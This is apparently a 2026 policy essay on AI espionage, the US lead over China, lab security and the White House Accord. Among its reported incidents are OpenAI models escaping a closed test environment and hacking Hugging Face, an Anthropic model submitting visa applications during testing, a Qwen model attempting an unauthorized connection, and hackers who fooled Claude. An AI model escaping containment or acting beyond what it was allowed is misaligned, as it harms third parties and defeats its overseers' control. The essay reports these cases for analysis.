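A lab that builds the most capable model can choose who uses it first. About 200 organizations checked their own code with Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. If foreign hackers need eight months to get a model that finds the same flaws, a bank with early access has eight months to repair its software. If a Chinese lab had built the model first, Chinese hackers might have had the head start. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that advanced AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against others' misuse of AI.

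Better models may also help catch insiders. A model could read far more of a company's access records than a security team can, and alert the team when an engineer uploads hundreds of pages to a personal account. Google missed Linwei Ding's uploads for more than a year.

Leading in AI also gives Washington some say over who gets a powerful model. According to *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls* (Mitchell, 2026), the administration blocked the release of two Anthropic models in June 2026 on national security grounds and restored access several weeks later. It could not have done that to a model from a Chinese company. But foreign hackers can pay to use the American models that are on sale, as the group that fooled Claude in 2025 did, so adversaries get some of the benefit of the American lead.

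The country with the leading labs is also the first to learn what new models can do. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that Mythos Preview had revealed "very real risks to cybersecurity", which could disrupt finance, critical infrastructure and national security. Anthropic could give that warning before it released the model. If an adversary had built the model in secret, an attack might have been how Americans learned what it could do.

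Leading in AI gives early warning, but it also exposes the leading lab to new dangers before anyone knows how to contain them. Mitchell reported that in July two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and carried out about 17,600 hacking actions within a week.

These advantages mostly concern attacks on other organizations. The argument most relevant to theft from the labs is that if a lab keeps improving its models, a stolen copy becomes outdated and the thief has to steal again.

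### The leader as a target

Spies have the most to gain by stealing from the leader, and they gain more as the lead grows. A government whose labs are two months behind would save at most two months by stealing the leader's model, while one a year behind could save nearly a year. If American labs pull further ahead, foreign intelligence agencies will have reason to spend more on getting into them.

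Clayton could reply that this is true of anything valuable, and that a bank deters robbers by buying a better vault rather than by holding less money. Falling behind wouldn't stop the spying either, because American labs would still have customer data and business plans worth stealing. The country would also face adversaries with better AI than its own.

That is a good reason to want the lead. But even by that argument, the protection comes from security, and a bigger lead requires better security. The security reviews reported by the *Financial Times* suggest that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can reliably keep out skilled state hackers, so their security needs to improve.

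### How much of a lead survives a theft

A theft can erase a lead within days, even one that took months to build, but how much it erases depends on what the thief takes. If a lab's best model is eight months ahead of a foreign rival's, the rival would need eight months to match it on its own.

Eight months is a realistic starting lead. Trump's adviser David Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months in June, according to *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The other figures are invented, and the example assumes that the lab and its rival otherwise progress at the same speed and that the lab does not respond to the theft.

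Suppose the rival first steals the lab's road map for its next models. The road map shows which approaches the lab thinks are worth pursuing, so the rival can skip a few dead ends. If that saves the rival one month, the lab is still seven months ahead.

Suppose instead that the rival steals a training method, and that four months of the lab's eight-month lead came from working out that method. The rival skips those four months of research but needs one month to make the method work with its own chips and data, so it gains three months and the lab stays five months ahead.

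Finally, suppose it steals the weights. The rival skips all eight months of work and needs only one month to get the model running.

| What the rival steals | What the rival gains | Lead once the rival has used it | Lead a year after the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| Road map | 1 month | 7 months | 7 months |
| Training method | 3 months | 5 months | 5 months |
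| Model weights | 7 months | 1 month | 1 to 8 months |

The range in the last row depends on whether the rival can improve the model it stole. If it can only run the copy, the lab's lead grows by a month every month. Eight months after the theft, the lead is back to eight months, because the rival's own research has only just produced a model as good as the copy. In that case, stealing the method does more lasting damage than stealing the weights.

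If the rival can improve the copy as fast as the lab improves the original, the lead stays at one month. A real rival would probably improve it more slowly. It could train the stolen model further and have it write code for the next one, but it would lack the lab's methods and the staff who developed them.

A longer lead doesn't help much against the theft of weights. Whether the lab started 8 months ahead or 12, it is one month ahead once the rival has the stolen model running. The rival gains 7 months in the first case and 11 in the second. A longer lead is more useful against the theft of plans and methods, because those save the rival a fixed amount of work.

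The argument that a stolen model becomes outdated also depends on the thief stealing only once. A spy who copied the latest weights every four months would keep the lab's lead between one and five months, however fast the lab worked. The lab would have to find the spy to recover its full lead.

A shortage of chips would limit the commercial damage more than the damage from spying. With few chips, the rival couldn't serve millions of customers, so the lab would keep much of its commercial lead. Hacking takes far less computing power. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network at a typical cost of $168, so an intelligence agency might need only a small supply of chips.

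### Whether haste crowds out security

Competition can also make a lab easier to steal from, if its managers put off security work to release models sooner. People familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that this happened there. The Reuters report, from early November 2026, also appeared in AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had been raising security concerns since before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The staff went to top executives and the board, and some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors such as Google and Anthropic than about security. They argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about OpenAI's technology fairly easily.

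Much of their concern was about how much any one employee could see. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single store, and anyone with access could read technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The store's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them. The company also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, widely used services for sharing code and messages.

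Alfozan seems to have benefited from this openness. He used the staff AI assistant to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and learn which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to a court filing that AsiaOne cited.

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, blamed competition. He wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even when the threat comes from the country's greatest adversaries.

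The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes a similar choice. Months before OpenAI's models escaped in July, two employees emailed top executives to warn them about security. The executives told them that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The dispute was about containing a model rather than stopping spies, but it is further evidence that release dates took priority over security.

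OpenAI disputes part of this account. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said the company is one of the world's most targeted organizations and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and governments. She said its recent actions showed the security program "doing its job". The company said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the main store does not contain model weights. One of Reuters' sources agreed that OpenAI had restricted access to sensitive work.

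OpenAI's priorities appear to have changed. In August, after the models escaped but before anyone found the recorder, the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improving its security infrastructure, according to one of the sources. On 2 November, the day before Reuters published its report, OpenAI announced a further security sprint with outside researchers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026).

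The accounts are credible, though most of the sources are anonymous and some of the practices they describe may have ended. A warning that a foreign government could get in is not evidence that one did. But the complaint about code fits the Hacktron break-in, where researchers reached internal code through a single employee's account. If OpenAI's separate stores work as it describes, a similar intruder would be more likely to take methods than weights. In the illustrative example, the lab would then lose three months of its lead instead of seven.

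Labs do not have to rush, and a successful lab has more money and staff to spend on security than a struggling one. But a large lead over China does little to relieve the pressure to cut corners when the next American lab is only a few months behind. The competitors that OpenAI's managers were reportedly watching were American.

### Anthropic's delay and the administration's case for speed

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text. The company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and the security of its weights. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026,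 *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Amodei had argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that labs must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. But he opposes stopping altogether, partly because, as he wrote in Part 2, "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also wants to keep US export controls. He therefore agrees with Clayton that losing the race would be dangerous.

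They differ on how much of the lead the United States can safely give up. Amodei thinks the country is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points but considers even Anthropic's idea of good safety practice "woefully inadequate".

Trump worries more about losing the lead. In July he said he was looking at controls on AI, but China had "virtually no controls" and he didn't want restrictions that would put the United States second, Mitchell reported. In September, the day after Amodei first called for a slowdown, Trump said that winning would itself help address the risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters. This makes some sense, because caution at American labs can't make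 a Chinese model safe.

Sacks also called Amodei's proposals for legislation "regulatory capture", meaning a company shapes the rules to suit itself, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He had already pointed out in September that labs don't need the government's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*.

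Anthropic's delay proves Sacks right about permission, but it also shows why a lab might want its competitors to face the same rules. While Anthropic waits, another American lab can train a comparable model, and a spy can try to steal that one instead. The safety of the American lead therefore depends on the least protected lab near the front. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day.

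In the illustrative example, a six-week delay would shorten the lab's lead from 8 months to about 6.5. Losing the weights would shorten it by 7 months if the rival could keep pace from then on. Judged only by its effect on the lead, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of that theft by at least about 21 percentage points (1.5 divided by 7). If the stolen copy became outdated, the delay would have to lower the chance by more.

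A delay at one American lab could leave the country almost no worse off if another was equally advanced and kept going. The administration therefore has less reason to worry about such a delay than about a rule that slows every American lab at once.

Outsiders can't easily judge how much Anthropic gave up. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Anthropic also announced the delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut, when a reputation for care could be worth a good deal to its shareholders.

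### What Clayton's argument needs

Leading in AI protects the United States only if its hospitals, banks and power companies get the best models early and fix the flaws the models find. If a power company takes nine months to repair a flaw, an eight-month lead leaves it exposed for a month. In that case, more engineers might protect the company better than a stronger model would.

The labs also have to become harder to steal from as their models improve. Otherwise each new model increases the reward for theft, and American companies pay for their adversaries' research. This applies to every lab near the frontier, since a spy needs to get into only one of them.

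The argument also holds only if rivals have trouble building on what they steal. Whether they do depends on their chips and researchers, which an American lab can't change by releasing a better model. Export controls might help, but they would do less to stop an intelligence agency that needs only enough chips for hacking.

Without these conditions, a lead in AI would not make the labs' secrets any safer. The United States would still have good reason to stay ahead, because it would rather have better AI than worse when facing foreign spies.

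## What have the government and the companies done?

The government has mostly worked to get AI companies to control their own models and report what goes wrong, and has left most of the work of keeping spies out to them. The task force Clayton leads has agreed with six companies on deadlines for safety teams and auditors, but not for protecting model weights. OpenAI and Meta have restricted parts of their offices, and OpenAI and Anthropic have hired people from the intelligence agencies. Outsiders can't easily tell how well these measures work.

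### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, five days after the White House Accord. The group reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump wanted it "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Twelve days later, Clayton told CNBC that the country must stay ahead, which was close to the job description Trump had given him.

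Clayton chairs the group, with three vice chairs: Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce; and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Clayton is the only one of the four whose regular job includes countering foreign spies. According to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026), Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were also to take part.

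The White House AI task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day term (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The term should end around 12 February 2027. The task force has the same 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

Reuters reported that, of the three committees, Michael leads the one on reporting and response, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson the one on law enforcement and responsibility. Kupor is a surprising choice because he doesn't run the government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which already helps utilities defend their networks. Outside the committees, Clayton and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, were to lead a working group on carrying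 out the White House Accord.

Clayton said David Sacks would lead a risk study. This is apparently the study Gold described, which the task force commissioned from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The council consists mainly of experts from outside the government, so its study may be more independent than one by the task force's members. But it will depend on what the agencies and the labs choose to tell the council.

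The first meeting reportedly included no discussion of new laws or rules, which was consistent with the administration's earlier position. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that when the companies signed the accord, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety, security and public trust also require the government's involvement.

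### What the White House Accord asks of the companies

The accord is two pages long. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

1. Internal controls to monitor what each model can do and how well it is aligned, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
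2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to oversee all of this and receive reports from both sets of auditors.

Companies listed on US stock markets have their accounts audited in much the same way, under rules that the SEC enforced while Clayton chaired it. But the law requires those audits, and an outside body sets the standards for them. The AI companies are writing their own standards, and Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord morally binding. It may still have some legal force, because the FTC can pursue companies that deceive consumers, which might include a company that publicly promises an audit and doesn't carry it out.

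None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, concerns espionage or the protection of model weights. The controls are meant to monitor a model's behavior, which doesn't change when someone copies the model, so a company could keep every promise in the accord and still have its weights stolen.

This is a step back from earlier promises. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were among seven companies that promised the Biden White House they would invest in protecting unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders. Those promises were also voluntary, with no deadlines or outside auditors. The 2026 accord provides for outside auditors, but at least in Mascellino's account, their audits don't cover theft.

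A California law passed in 2025 requires the largest developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorized transfer by outsiders or their own staff, but it doesn't set a minimum level of protection. It requires developers to report a theft of weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, so they probably wouldn't have to report a theft by a government that quietly used the model for espionage.

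### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no dates, but the task force and the six companies agreed on some when they met on 3 December. Elon Musk's SpaceX is now listed as one of the six in place of xAI. The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026) lists all the dates.

By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Reuters' *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

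Four weeks is very little time to choose an auditor for technology this new, but hiring one is much easier than completing an audit, and none of the five commitments sets a date for finishing the first audit. The standards are due a month after the hiring, so an auditor could start work before there is much to audit against. But all the dates fall before the task force's term ends in February, so Clayton can check whether the companies have met them.

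The companies haven't finished their standards, so they could still add requirements for protecting model weights. An auditor could check, for instance, how many employees can copy the weights and whether a large transfer would set off an alarm. But the wording Reuters quoted about the controls concerns models that access systems "in unexpected ways", not people who do.

### Incident reports and help against spies

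The task force's first "action" followed a lab's own mistake. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman who said an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. The leaders warned companies about late notification the same week. The officials receiving the applications were the ones who needed to know about the mistake, and no foreign government had done anything to Anthropic.

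Michael's committee is working on a way for labs to send the government "early warnings" of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", Reuters reported. (A jailbreak is a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards.) A break-in by foreign hackers could count as a breach, so labs might use the same channel to report spying as well as misbehaving models. But a lab can report only what it has noticed, and by then the spy may already have the information he wanted. The report would mostly help other labs, and only if the government passed it on. For example, if one lab discovered that an applicant had used a false identity, the others would want to check whether the same person had applied to them.

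With counterintelligence help, the agencies tell a lab something it could not have found out itself. Suppose US intelligence intercepts messages in which a foreign officer discusses an engineer at a frontier lab. A warning might let the lab limit the engineer's access before anything is stolen. But the messages may be innocent, and the warning could reveal how the agency got them. Few people at the lab may have the security clearance to hear it. If the engineer is a US citizen or permanent resident, surveillance rules also limit what the agency can share about him.

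The administration has promised some help of this kind. An executive order of 2 June 2026 made it US policy to protect American intellectual property and technological advantages from foreign adversaries, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). But that policy statement does not by itself assign anyone to a lab or fund background checks, and as of the July House hearing the administration had no dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI. The clearest offer of help is Michael Kratsios's promise to warn companies about distillation campaigns.

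In July, the White House announced a group that brings AI developers together with providers of essential services to share information about software flaws that advanced AI finds, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). This could help a hospital or an energy company repair its systems sooner, but it would help protect an AI lab from spies only if the flaw was in software the lab uses.

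### The breach at the intelligence agencies

Clayton had told CNBC that "we as a government" need to be wary too. Within six weeks, on 24 November, *The New York Times* reported a breach of the government's own systems. According to Stanciuc's summary of the report, hackers had breached an unclassified system used by the CIA, Clayton's own office and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images. Analysts use the system to study public and commercially available material. The newspaper's sources said that classified material was not at risk, and one said the agencies had resolved the problem.

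It is not clear what the hackers saw. Even if every document on the system was public, a record of analysts' searches could show a foreign government which subjects worried the United States.

Some of the sources believed the hackers had used Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer released in 2026. The FBI had warned earlier in November that Artex can break into a network in under three hours. Investigators didn't know who was responsible, but two sources thought the early signs, including the use of Artex, suggested China. The choice of tool is weak evidence by itself, because hackers from other countries can use Artex too, and might choose it to make investigators suspect China. If the sources are right about the tool, the breach supports Clayton's claim that AI amplifies existing cyber risks.

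By the time the breach became public, the White House had named Clayton acting national cyber director. Kirsten Davies, whom it had named the week before, can't take the post until the Senate confirms her. The cyber director advises the president and coordinates cyber policy across the government, but doesn't run other agencies' networks.

Clayton now has a say in nearly every part of the government's response, which could speed up decisions. He also formally holds both of the posts whose holders were supposed to co-lead the accord working group. But he has three demanding jobs and a smaller intelligence office than his predecessors had. He is also responsible for coordinating the defense of federal networks, and hackers have just got into one that his own office used, so someone else should probably review what went wrong.

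### The senators' letter

In a letter dated 17 November, a week before news of the breach, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked Clayton's task force for a national effort against AI-enabled cyberattacks. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, which published the letter. Rounds, a Republican, chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity.

The senators gave four reasons for urgency: the PHP flaws, reports from banks that unauthorized AI agents had got into customers' accounts, a series of cyberattacks in Japan, and a test by the AI company Cohere. In the test, Cohere found that a Chinese Qwen model had tried to connect to a server in China without authorization. The senators acknowledged that this did not establish deliberate malicious behavior. The Qwen case is the closest thing to espionage in the letter, and it involves a foreign model that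 Americans might install themselves.

The senators wanted hospitals, utilities and small businesses, not only the largest technology companies, to have AI tools that find flaws, test repairs and block attacks. They also wanted security standards for these AI agents, since an agent that can repair a program can also damage it. As a first step, they proposed a national "grand challenge" to show that AI can shorten the time between discovering a serious flaw and protecting the systems that have it.

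That is worth measuring because attackers can succeed if they act before the repair is made. The senators also asked for a plan with milestones, responsible agencies and the necessary money, but the task force can't fully provide any of these on its own. They did not ask for measures to stop spies from stealing a lab's secrets.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta do about spies

The *Financial Times* gave the best account of the companies' own measures in a report of 24 November, which Constantin summarized. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Its private meeting rooms are in a separate area from those open to visitors and have different access rules. Anthropic has recruited people from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. It told the newspaper it also has strict vetting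 and access controls. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a Menlo Park building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice presidents need approval to visit.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both brought in experienced former security and intelligence officials. Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, became OpenAI's head of corporate security in August 2025, and the company's board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led the NSA. Anthropic set up a national security advisory council in 2025 whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. Mahairas and Nakasone were both at OpenAI when someone hid a recorder in its conference room. Their expertise did not prevent that, but staff found the device in about two days.

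Restricted areas directly address that sort of incident by limiting who can enter a room, and a turnstile records who went in. They also make it harder for researchers to get ideas from colleagues' work, and Meta's other engineers now see less of what the Superintelligence Lab is doing.

Insider-risk monitoring is more useful for files. The software typically builds a profile of what each employee normally opens and copies, then alerts the security team to anything unusual. It will flag an engineer who suddenly downloads a thousand documents about someone else's project, but it may miss one who copies ten relevant documents a week, and it can't detect what he remembers from a meeting.

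Monitoring can also discourage employees from telling reporters things the public would want to know. Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's security problems comes from employees who spoke to reporters. A system for catching leaks to foreign governments can also catch leaks to reporters, and a company may be tempted to use it that way.

Vetting works best against applicants with false identities. North Korea's remote workers depend on never appearing in person, so a company can stop the simplest version of the scheme by interviewing applicants face to face and requiring them to collect their laptops at the office. Vetting is much less useful against someone who was honest when hired and changed later, because a lab would need to repeat the checks and might still find nothing.

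The companies have little reason to publicize their failures, and the *Financial Times* relied on a person familiar with each company's plans for some of the details. The list of measures is believable, but it doesn't include results, such as how many suspicious applicants a lab turned away or how often monitoring found a real theft.

### Whether to screen foreign staff more strictly

The Google engineer convicted by a jury and the OpenAI engineer awaiting trial are both foreign nationals. Some people who worry about espionage therefore want labs to scrutinize foreign staff more closely than Americans. Others think this would be unjust and would drive away people the labs need.

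The security case for it is serious. A government has more power over its own citizens, even those living abroad, than over other people. It can threaten their relatives, refuse to renew their passports or offer them a good job at home. China's 2017 intelligence law also requires Chinese citizens to support the state's intelligence work. An engineer who has no wish to spy may still find it very hard to refuse.

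Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2024 that he had written a memo criticizing the company's security, and that its human resources staff then told him it was racist to worry about Chinese Communist Party espionage. OpenAI fired him that year and said his security concerns were not the reason. If his account is right, fear of seeming prejudiced can make it harder to discuss a real threat.

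The labs depend heavily on foreign researchers. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers were accepted at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top researchers working at US institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. A lab that excluded Chinese researchers would lose much of the field's talent to competitors, some of them in China.

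Researchers can also leave because of how a company talks about their country. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist who worked at Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that he had left partly because he objected to its statements about China. He moved to another American company, Google DeepMind, but other researchers who leave for this reason might go home instead.

Federal law limits what labs can do, because it bars most employers from discriminating by national origin and, in many cases, by citizenship. The law makes exceptions for jobs with legal security requirements, but an employer can misjudge when they apply. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX for refusing to hire refugees and people with asylum. The company had said export rules prevented it from employing them. The department dropped the case in 2025.

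Export rules sometimes make an employee's nationality relevant. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in California, the rules can treat this as an export to the employee's home country, and the company may need a license. Permanent residents are exempt, so this kind of screening would not have covered Alfozan, who has been one since 2020.

Screening by nationality would also produce many false alarms. Suppose a lab employs 1,000 foreign nationals, two of whom are spies, and its screening catches half the spies and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It would flag one spy and about 50 innocent people, and miss the other spy. The numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever spies are rare, and the innocent people flagged would lose promotions or jobs.

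The fear alone can do damage. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities after the China Initiative. They reported in 2023 that 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers and that some had considered leaving the country.

It also would not cover Americans who spy for other countries. John Rogers, the former Federal Reserve adviser convicted in 2026, is a US citizen, and so was one of the two former Twitter employees charged in 2019 with acting for Saudi Arabia.

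Screening based on access would be fairer and probably more effective. Labs would, for example, put everyone who can copy the weights of an unreleased model through the same demanding checks, including questions about foreign contacts and money, and repeat them every few years. Some foreign staff would still have more to explain than their American colleagues, because they have more relatives and friends abroad. Labs should treat that as a reason to ask how they can support these employees if someone pressures their families, not as evidence against them.

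Labs would also need to protect their records of employees' debts and foreign relatives, which would be very useful to anyone trying to recruit those employees as spies. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers, whom US officials linked to China, had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people.

### Which measures answer which threat

| Threat | Main response so far | What is missing |
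|---|---|---|
| An employee takes secrets | Restricted areas, access controls and monitoring at the labs | Outside checks on whether they work |
| An applicant uses a false identity | Vetting by the labs | A reliable way for labs to warn each other |
| Foreign hackers break into a lab | The lab's own security, and reports to the government afterwards | A minimum standard for protecting weights |
| A rival distills a model | Closing accounts, and promised government warnings | A penalty that works against a company in China |
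| Hackers use AI against infrastructure | The July coordination group and Kupor's committee | Money and staff to make repairs quickly |
| A lab's own model hacks someone | The White House Accord, its deadlines and the reporting system | A completed outside audit |

The government has done most about the last of these, which isn't espionage. That is understandable, because models from several labs have already got into other organizations' systems, and a lab that can't contain its own model may not be good at keeping intruders out. But Clayton warned about spies, and it is still mainly up to the labs to prevent the theft of a frontier model's weights, the most damaging theft spies could commit. The most useful addition would be a minimum security standard with an outside audit, and the task force could ask for one without a new law.

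The measures also cover only the companies that take part. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the accord, although their data centers run models for Anthropic and OpenAI. A spy who can't get into a lab directly may succeed through a supplier, as researchers did when they reached OpenAI's code through another company's forum software.

The government and the companies can do little about coercion. If a foreign official threatens an engineer's parents, the engineer needs to be able to report it without losing his job. A lab could offer that, and the FBI could help, but neither can do much to protect his parents in another country.

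Training methods may be impossible to protect completely, because engineers remember them when they change jobs. California, where most of the frontier labs are, doesn't enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, although a lab can sue an employee who takes documents.
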